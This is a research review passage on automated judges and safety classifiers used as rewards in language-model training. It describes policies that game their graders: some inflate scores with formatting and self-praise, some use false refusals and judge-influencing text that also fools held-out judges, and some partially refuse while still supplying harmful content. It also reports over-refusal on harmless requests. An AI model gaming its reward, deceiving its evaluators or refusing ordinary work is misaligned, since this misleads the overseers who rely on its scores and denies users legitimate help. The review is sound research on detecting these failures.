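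Using a stronger judge did not fix every problem. Strong judges favored the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b over the original model when they graded with the rubric. Without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automated graders. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded including particular content, and few penalized mistakes or padding. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric has the same omissions, however capable it is. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, so their preference does not prove that the original model was better.

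### Outputs that deceive the held-out judge too

In all these cases, the held-out judge detected something that the training judge missed. Liu and colleagues found that this does not always happen. They used gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels. Some were non-reasoning judges, which gave a grade immediately, and others were reasoning judges, which first wrote out an analysis. They then trained three policies with each kind of judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

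With non-reasoning training judges, the two judges' scores diverged as expected. Most of the policies eventually got the highest possible grade from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. A larger training judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy and rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b also failed to prevent it.

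With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone who relied on the two-judge test would have concluded that these policies were a success. When the researchers read the highest-scoring Llama policy's outputs, they found the false refusals described earlier and text meant to influence the judge.

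The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different grading method, in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. In creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. The other two policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result partly depends on what the model could do before training. The researchers also rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn it about the pattern, but it still failed to detect the trick.

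A divergence between two judges is thus good evidence of a problem, but agreement is only weak evidence that there is none. Agreement was especially likely in this experiment because the training judges had learned from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges had imitated its written reasoning as well as its grades. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the grades alone, the policies lost the held-out judge's approval, just as they had with non-reasoning judges. A likely explanation is that judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them could exploit gpt-oss-120b too. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was also deceived and had no part in training the judges. But GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and its failure does not show how a less closely related judge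 would have done.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured before policy training, did not predict how gpt-oss-120b would rate the resulting policies. On a test set of ordinary outputs, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But gpt-oss-120b came to rate policies trained with the non-reasoning judge poorly, while it continued to rate those trained with the reasoning judge well.

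### An apparent contradiction about reasoning judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result for reasoning judges on a creative writing task. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Each smaller judge then picked the better of two stories written by a policy, and they trained the policy to write more stories like the chosen one. The large judge also served as the held-out judge.

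The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge on stories written by people more often than the judges that answered immediately did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the large judge. These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons. When the judges and policies had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961, while the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460.

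The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the held-out judge answered immediately and wrote no reasoning, so the reasoning judges could learn only from its verdicts. The reasoning judges that failed for Liu and colleagues also learned only from verdicts. In both studies, the policies with the highest held-out scores came from training judges that had learned to work in the same way as the held-out judge. That similarity may explain the scores, but this is a conjecture because the studies also differ in task and training method. If it is right, a high held-out score partly measures how closely the two judges resemble each other. Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the judge they used as a reference, and their limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

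### A bias that the researchers planted

Researchers who lack a trustworthy reference can deliberately build an error into the judge. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a bonus for a chosen feature to a language model's score. They could then track the score with and without the bonus and see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They dated the onset to the first step where the bonus noticeably raised the reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs.

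To see how much the exploitation hurt performance, the researchers tested the trained policies on two benchmarks. They used IFBench, which tests instruction following, for policies trained on instruction-following prompts, and HealthBench for policies trained on medical prompts.

| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
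| Bonus for certain words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for a friendly tone | not exploited | 43.2 |

Every policy that exploited a bonus did worse than the policy trained without one. Two of the medical policies still finished slightly above their starting point, so they had learned something useful as well as the shortcut. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5, the reverse of their order on IFBench. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happens to give higher scores to some of the habits the policies learned.

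After a policy first earned a bonus, the shortcut usually spread within about 100 steps, so a team that runs its held-out judge only every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition. The exception was the fixed format, which was hard for the model to produce even when asked.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the onset in training logs. It can read the prompts, outputs and rewards but not the score without the bonus. It detected all six cases, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at a few outputs from each of 16 steps in isolation, missed three of the six. Such monitors can miss a change like a friendly closing line, which looks innocent in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all of them.

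The experiment gives unusually clear evidence that policies exploit a judge's errors, but only for the planted error. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, both scored quality and checked for the feature. Any natural bias it has affects the reference score too, so the comparison cannot reveal it. The planted features are also easy to recognize, which may not be true of a judge's natural errors.

### An accidental case with an answer key

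*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that nobody planted. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards to teach them when to decline unanswerable questions. In one of the 16 runs, the policy was Qwen3-4B and the only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer to a HotpotQA question with the known correct answer. Little changed for 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the policy's accuracy on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

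GPT-4o had graded that benchmark too. Su checked whether the answers contained the correct answer or its main words:

| Model, 150 SimpleQA questions | Correct according to GPT-4o | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The policy had not improved. Of the answers that GPT-4o marked as correct, 85% did not contain the correct answer. Both the 31.3% and the 95% on the training curve are therefore far too high. The 31.3% comes from a fixed sample at the end of training, and Su does not explain why it is so much lower than the 95%.

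This was judge error and not sampling noise, since the result varied by only about one point when Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. To test whether the formatting mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the original model's answers without changing their content. The share marked as correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The trained policy gained nothing from reformatting in three of four tests, which Su takes as a sign that its style already suited the judge. In the fourth, it gained 10 points, which fits that explanation less well. Reformatting may also have changed what some answers said, which could account for part of the increases.

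In this run, the judge was too prone to error even when the correct answer was known. A crude text match exposed the problem, even though it misses paraphrases, because its own errors did not depend on formatting.

Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line version and reports no further cases in many later runs. But the new judge still both trains the model and evaluates it. A sudden jump in its grades would stand out, but a slow drift might not, unless someone keeps comparing the grades with the correct answers.

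### A second judge on 81 prompts

Most teams that check their results with a second judge do so on a small scale. In *Autorubric*, a paper about software for rubric-based grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795 (p = 0.032). When GPT-5.4-mini graded the model before and after training, the rise was only 0.023 (p = 0.243).

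As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, their design does not establish that about 40% of the improvement was inflation. They generated new responses for the second judge, so the two figures differ in both the judge and the responses. They had also picked the best of ten checkpoints by its score on the same 81 prompts, so the winner's curse inflates the first figure, and the improvement would probably shrink somewhat on new responses even with the same judge. The second judge may also just use a narrower range of scores.

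The sample is also too small. If the effect measured with GPT-5.4-mini is real, a study would need about 460 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A better check would be to choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts, generate and save responses to a new set, and give those same responses to both judges. This would take little more work than what the researchers did.

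### What people have to check

None of these designs measures how good the outputs are by human standards. When the two judges' scores diverge, at least one judge has become less reliable, and someone has to read the outputs to confirm which. The policy may have improved if both scores rise, but it may also have learned to deceive both judges. Even if the held-out judge applies its rubric correctly, people still have to decide whether the rubric measures the right things.

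Researchers often compare a held-out judge with people, but not always on the outputs that matter. Raychev and colleagues' large judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. That figure does not measure how well the judge rates stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a similar judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. This supports the panel's verdicts on individual criteria but does not establish that an answer meeting those criteria is good. In the planted-bias study, five of the researchers labeled 120 responses without knowing which stage of training they came from, but they labeled only how visible the shortcut was, not the quality of the response.

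*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a more direct check. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models, without seeing the judge's scores or which model and training step each response came from. The evaluation judge agreed with the authors on how the responses ranked about as well as the authors agreed with one another. But it appeared to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. The paper therefore uses the judge to track changes during training, and not to state how harmful a policy is, which a safety report usually needs to do.

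The number of human labels needed depends on the size of the effect. If people gave yes-or-no verdicts on 300 outputs from the peak of a run and 300 from its end, the difference in the share of yes verdicts would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is enough to confirm a fall of 22 points, like the one on science prompts, but not a fall of 3, like the one on medical prompts. For the policy that deceived gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, a few outputs would have been enough, since Liu and colleagues found the same trick throughout the 100 or so they read.

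## Experiments with safety classifiers and safety judges as rewards

A quality judge can grade every answer, but a safety judge detects outputs that become rare when training works. In the main run by Lee and colleagues, a held-out judge labeled 10.3% of the policy's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe early in training and 3.0% later. The value of the safety figure then depends on the few responses still labeled unsafe and on whether people would consider them harmful.

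The researchers, who published their study in November 2026, trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. On harmful prompts, the policy earned its reward for harmless responses. On the others it earned it for not refusing, so a policy that refused everything would do badly. The researchers compared six versions of the reward:

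| Reward | How it works |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm according to Jev |
| Yes/no | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Probability with referral | Like the first, but gpt-4o-mini decides when Jev is unsure |
| Language-model verdict | gpt-4o-mini gives every response a 1 or a 0 |
| Probability plus helpfulness | Like the first, with extra reward for helpful answers to the other prompts |
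| WildGuard | Like the first, with the open safety classifier WildGuard in place of Jev |

Each version ran at least twice on each model, except the yes/no and WildGuard versions, which ran only on Llama. Two held-out judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses the policy wrote during training.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues call Jev confident when its probability of harm is at least 0.93 or below 0.07. A team could send the uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but harmful responses that Jev confidently passes would never get that second look. The researchers therefore treat them as the blind spot. They tracked it with two fractions, in which a held-out judge decides what counts as harmful:

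Share = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all harmful responses

Amount = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all responses

Both fractions cover only responses to harmful prompts. They can move in opposite directions, as they did in the main run when Qwen3Guard was the reference:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Amount that Jev confidently passed | 1.48% | 0.54% |
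| Share that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |

The amount of harm that the judge missed fell by 64%, but its share of all harm rose because the rest fell by 72%. The researchers call this pattern *concentration*. Anyone who saw only the share might conclude that the policy was learning to hide harm from the judge. The researchers reserve the word *escape* for a statistically significant rise in the amount of harm that the policy writes and the judge misses.

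In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the share of harmful responses that fall in the blind spot rises from 10% to 100% in both outcomes. The outcomes differ only in the number of harmful responses, which is 20 in the good outcome and 60 in the bad one.

### Rewarding the judge's probability

The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness term, and fell significantly in seven. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it fell in ten of the 11. However, the share of harm that was missed rose in most of them. The policies also improved on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama gave harmful answers to 28.7% of these requests before training. After training with the plain probability reward, it did so for 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other.

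So a policy trained with a judge that has a blind spot does not necessarily learn to exploit it. This result may not hold for longer training. These runs lasted 300 steps, and the policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b in the experiment by Liu and colleagues trained for much longer before their scores rose sharply. Lee and colleagues also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

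### A yes/no reward from the same judge

With the yes/no reward, the amount of missed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. Both increases were significant, and missed harm also rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b's labels. On HarmBench, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so that benchmark would not have revealed the increase in missed harm.

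The judge was the same in both cases, so the form of the reward must have made the difference. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose eight rewards are all equal. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups under the yes/no reward and 70–75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues add that the yes/no reward gave an oversized signal in the remaining groups, because their scores varied about seven times as much as under the probability reward. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of that difference, so the larger share of groups with equal rewards seems the more likely cause.

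Suppose seven of the eight responses are refusals with a harm probability of 0.002, and the eighth is a harmful answer with a probability of 0.05. Jev passes all eight. Under the yes/no reward they all get 1, and the policy learns nothing. Under the probability reward, the harmful answer gets 0.95 and the refusals get 0.998. After GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, the harmful answer ends up at −2.65, a stronger penalty than the −1.73 for flagged responses in the example at the start. The probability reward can therefore discourage harmful answers that the judge passes, if the judge gives them even a slightly higher harm probability than refusals. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

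Other yes/no signals gave weaker evidence. When gpt-4o-mini supplied all the verdicts, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell slightly in both Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. Using gpt-4o-mini only for Jev's uncertain cases produced the same pattern. It also raised Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, from 28.7% to 49.7% in one run and 39.3% in the other. In a later check, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses among the uncertain cases but wrongly flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones.

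The researchers also split the prompts by subject. The rise under the yes/no reward was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points for the remaining prompts. However, health prompts made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the others account for roughly two-thirds of the additional missed harm. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the change on health prompts was not significant.

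Developers who train a policy against a lie detector, or against a monitor that reads its reasoning, take the same risk that the policy will learn to pass without changing the behavior being checked.

### When the held-out judges disagree

The runs with WildGuard as the training judge had no clear result because the two held-out judges' labels conflicted. By Qwen3Guard's labels, total harm in the first run fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, and the harm that WildGuard confidently missed stayed at 0.2–0.3%. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the harm that WildGuard confidently missed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the first run and also rose in the second, but not significantly.

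Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team using it as the only held-out judge would have seen no problem. Two benchmarks with their own graders also disagreed. HarmBench showed a large improvement, but the average harm score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. The description of the responses favors gpt-oss-120b's judgment, since an opening refusal does not make the rest harmless, but no humans labeled them.

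The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains a similar disagreement. The team trained Qwen3-4B with two rewards. The first gave 1 if Qwen3Guard considered the response safe and 0 otherwise. The second used a helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Two held-out judges then assessed the policy on a test set with 2,000 harmful prompts. These are the figures for the mode in which the model answers without first reasoning:

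| Policy | Unsafe according to Qwen3-235B | Unsafe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 13.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

The judges agree about the policy that refuses nearly everything, probably because a refusal is easy to recognize. They disagree by a factor of seven about how often the policy that usually answers still does harm. One judge's figure is one response in seven and the other's is one in fifty, though both figures show a large improvement. A reward that discourages refusals therefore makes the policy more useful but also makes its safety harder to measure. The team's summary of the results quotes the WildGuard figure.

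A second judge can still answer a narrower question, such as which of two training methods works better. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained models with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then scored the final outputs with four classifiers, including that one, to test whether choosing training examples more carefully beat the standard method. One way of choosing examples beat it by a wide margin on all four classifiers, and another did about as well as the standard method. *HIPO* (2026), which presents a method for making models follow safety instructions, also used three other judges because of possible reward hacking against its main one, and found the same trade-offs between methods. Errors that affect all the methods equally cancel out in such a comparison, but not when measuring how safe one policy is.

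### Refusals and nonsense

Useless outputs can also be safe. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used a safety judge much earlier than usual, during pretraining, when a model learns from raw text. In a comparison run without a judge, the model learned from single samples of its own output and collapsed into producing meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which the researchers noted were safe.

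Lee and colleagues rewarded their policies for not refusing ordinary requests, but this was only partly effective. Llama was judged less helpful than before training at all 15 checkpoints from the plain probability runs, and its final answers were much shorter. Qwen's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. Adding the helpfulness term made Llama more helpful than before training, while harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. Qwen remained less helpful than before training.

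Rewards seem to go wrong most easily on borderline requests. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images, some harmless and some risky. Simple rules supplied the reward, and the crudest version favored refusals. A much larger model, used as a held-out judge, classified 42.6% of the smallest policy's outputs as reward hacking on clear cases and 48.1% on ambiguous ones. Checking for words from a reference answer lowered these figures to 25.5% and 30.6%. On 54.9% of prompts, even a 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the crudest reward gave worse answers than it had before reinforcement learning. The held-out judge may be least reliable on ambiguous images, so judge error could explain part of the difference between clear and ambiguous cases.

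### What people made of the missed harm

All the amounts of missed harm above depend on a held-out judge's labels. Those judges overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold, according to the human audit described earlier, which covered the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. That estimate rests on just 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Eight of them (13.3%, 95% confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%) received a final human label of "harmful". The amounts above use Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label, which it had given to 18 of the 60 responses, and only two of those 18 received a final human label of "harmful".

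Any judge that sometimes flags harmless text will overstate harm once harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 180 harmful responses and 16 harmless ones. If training leaves only 5 harmful responses, it flags four or five of them and about 20 harmless ones. More than 80% of its flags are now wrong, and it reports a harm rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 0.5%, although the judge has not changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, of 6,642 outputs one automated judge had flagged as harmful, people rated only 1,437 as harmful. Other safety judges did little better than chance on outputs from unfamiliar models and settings.

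The audit also found harm that both judges had missed. Ten confidently passed responses received a final label of "harmful", so two of them must have come from the 98 that Jev and Qwen3Guard had both passed. Responses that both judges pass are by far the most common kind, and after weighting for this, the researchers estimate that 0.1% of them are harmful. If only a ninth of the harm that Qwen3Guard reported in these runs was real, that real harm also made up about 0.1% of responses. Harm that both judges missed may therefore have been about as common as harm that Jev missed and Qwen3Guard correctly flagged, although an estimate based on two responses could easily be far off.

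The human labels were not firm either. The two annotators gave the same label to about 85% of the responses that both felt able to judge. Since most labels were "harmless", they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement as a fraction of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 29 responses on which the annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label of one designated annotator. No confidently passed response was called harmful by both annotators.

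### Is there a true safety rate?

The same 60 responses can therefore have a harm rate of 0% if both annotators must agree that a response is harmful, 13.3% by the researchers' rule, or 33.3% if one vote is enough. For borderline outputs, there is no true harm rate until someone chooses a definition of harm and a rule for settling disagreements, although earlier sections treated the rate as a fixed number that a judge measures badly. Researchers should report both choices with any safety figure, because here the choice of rule mattered more than the sampling noise in 60 responses.

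Even if an evaluator applies the same definition and rule before and after training, measuring a change requires human labels from both ends, and this audit covered only the end. Suppose people would have confirmed 5% of the missed harm early in the main run and 13% later. The fall from 1.48% to 0.54% would then disappear, because both figures would correspond to about 0.07% of responses. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot test the change.

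Uncertain labels also make it hard to measure how accurate the judges are. The researchers gave stronger models the ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but whose final label was "harmful". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, the same one, and gpt-4o-mini flagged none. The models may have missed the same harms as Jev, or their verdicts may have matched those of the other annotator, who had not called the response harmful in any of the ten cases.

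A test on 267 harmful responses from an existing human-labeled dataset gives better evidence of a shared blind spot. Jev confidently rated 30 of them safe. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of the same 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

### Filtering out toxic text in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that human raters and an automatic safety score disagreed. The score came from Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion.

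The researchers trained language models on web pages after removing those with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. They chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation, which also used Perspective. In a second method, they filtered the models' outputs with a separate classifier to avoid relying on Perspective for both filtering and evaluation.

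Both methods were very effective by Perspective's scores. After a harmless prompt, the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic was 44% for the ordinary model, 17% for the model with the strictest training filter, and 1% when the researchers also filtered that model's outputs. Human raters confirmed that the models had become less toxic overall.

The raters and Perspective disagreed about the outputs that still scored badly after strong filtering. The raters judged most outputs with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The researchers therefore doubted that pushing the score lower would make the models less toxic. It might only add to the side effects, since the filtered models had become worse at predicting text about ethnic minorities and tweets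 in African-American English.

Perspective also rated the filtered model as more toxic after tweets in African-American English than after tweets in white-aligned English (22% against 14% on the same kind of measure), but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both cases. The raters often disagreed with one another, though less than those in the 2026 audit, with an agreement of 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The study provides better evidence about false alarms than about blind spots, because the researchers deliberately showed raters many high-scoring outputs.

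Perspective has since become widely used for both jobs. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool at every stage rewards its errors instead of catching them. If the filter removes harmless text about gay people, the model learns to write less of it, and Perspective scores this as an improvement.

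A judge can also change without notice. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective, researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net reduction of 49% in the number labeled toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

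Lee and colleagues planned for such changes, and when Jev moved to a new version, they rescored 4,324 responses for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the responses in each dataset. The new version confidently missed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old one. The check showed that the update had changed little and that the blind spot remained.

### Judges with a fixed idea of harm

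If part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm, a developer might reduce it by writing the right definition into the judge's instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 models, including three dedicated safety judges, to decide whether prompts were safe under several definitions. Under one definition, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even in a neutral request for information.

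On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They were about as accurate with the standard definition as with no definition, which suggests that they were applying a definition they had learned in training. Judges can do this and still agree closely with human labels, because most tests use a definition close to the one the judges already have.

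When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified sports-related text correctly, so they were not simply bad at following instructions. But some struggled with text that was harmful in the usual sense and unrelated to sport. Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of these cases.

A second judge from a different company may agree with the first because both learned similar definitions of safety, even if the developer asked them to apply another one. Tan and colleagues left the definition entirely to the models, since their safety instructions only asked whether a text was safe and did not define the word. They trained the policy with a judge that had learned from one model's answers to this question, then evaluated the policy by asking a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the same question. By that measure, the average safety score rose from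 76.9 to 91.1.

The built-in definition of safety may be close enough for a general chatbot, but it is less suitable for a newsroom that needs accurate descriptions of violence, or for a service in a country where advice about alcohol is unacceptable. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers who intend to apply their own policy may end up judging by a leading AI company's policy instead.

The researchers found a partial remedy, which was to remove the word "safety" and ask the judges to sort prompts into categories 1 and 2 under the same rules. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, though still fewer than they should have. The researchers caution that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with false information.

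## Studies of related judges: shared families, data and errors

Two safety judges that learned similar ideas of harm may make similar mistakes, so training a model with one and measuring its safety with the other removes only part of the circularity. How much it removes depends on how closely the judges are related. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from machine translation, because the field has many automatic judges and an annual competition in which people rate the translation systems.

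### Translation metrics that rise together

Translation researchers call their automatic judges *metrics*. COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are neural networks trained to score translations. chrF is much simpler and counts the short strings of characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it *metric interference* when researchers use the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

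In their main experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters wrote 20 candidate translations of each English sentence into Chinese. A metric then compared each candidate with the others, as if those were reference translations, and the system kept the candidate with the best average score. These are the results for two choices of metric:

| Metric that chose the output | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF |
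|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's ordinary output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each gave clearly higher scores to the outputs selected with that metric. xCOMET, which was not used for selection, also rose in both cases, while chrF fell by about 4 points. COMET and BLEURT disagreed for this language pair, but for the other three, each rose when the other was used to select outputs.

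The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used a metric related to COMET to choose the best of 1,024 candidates. Four bilingual people rated 50 English–Japanese translations for each setting. Their average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 69.4 to 74.6 for one with 72 billion, although chrF had begun to decline slightly with that many candidates. Choosing by metric can therefore improve translations in ways that chrF does not detect.

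Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET and chrF on individual sentences. When a larger model replaced the smaller one, the two metrics agreed for more than 70% of sentences on whether the output had improved. When the researchers used COMET to choose the outputs, the metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences, and for about 33% COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly but less, as one would expect if the two metrics' errors are correlated. The researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

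A 2024 translation competition showed this effect in practice. One system used COMET to choose its outputs. The organizers' automatic ranking placed it first in all 11 language pairs, but human ratings did not put it first in all of them. The automatic ranking combined two neural metrics other than COMET, one of them closely related to it.

Language-model judges behaved similarly in Chinese–English translation. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the outputs, its score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and the score from a second judge, InstructScore, rose slightly from −6.07 to −5.99. But two translation metrics fell, COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The same thing happened when InstructScore chose the outputs. A team that used either judge to check the other would have seen a small improvement while both translation metrics fell.

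Interference was weaker when the metric only filtered training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected by one of three metrics from a pool of 10 million. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. But in 25 of 27 comparisons, the nine evaluation metrics rated the filtered models above a model trained on random examples. Filtering therefore seems to help, although these scores can't show which filter is best.

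Related judges can also miss the same error. When Tan, Mitani and colleagues translated into Icelandic, a language their models handled poorly, the outputs often mixed in text from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Scores on every neural metric still rose as the number of candidates grew. Only the two metrics that count overlap with the reference translation fell, and they did so for every model except the largest. One of them, chrF, detected a failure that all the more accurate metrics missed, although it had understated the gains in Japanese.

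### Predicting the score without interference

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It estimates what COMET would have said about a translation if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use COMET, such as the same model's ordinary output.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
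3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict COMET's score from the other four scores.
4. Score the translations under evaluation with the same four metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of COMET's score.

Suppose COMET gives a translation 90, but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually get 86 from COMET. MINTADJUST then lowers the score to about 86. Its weakness is that three of those four metrics are neural, and COMET's choices inflate their scores too. The researchers hoped that combining several metrics would dilute their separate biases. That would not have worked well in the Icelandic case, where the neural metrics were all wrong in the same direction.

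The method was tested on pairs of systems from the 2024 competition that included the system that relied on COMET. The accuracy measure compares how strongly the metric's scores and the human ratings indicate that one system is better than the other, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
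| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
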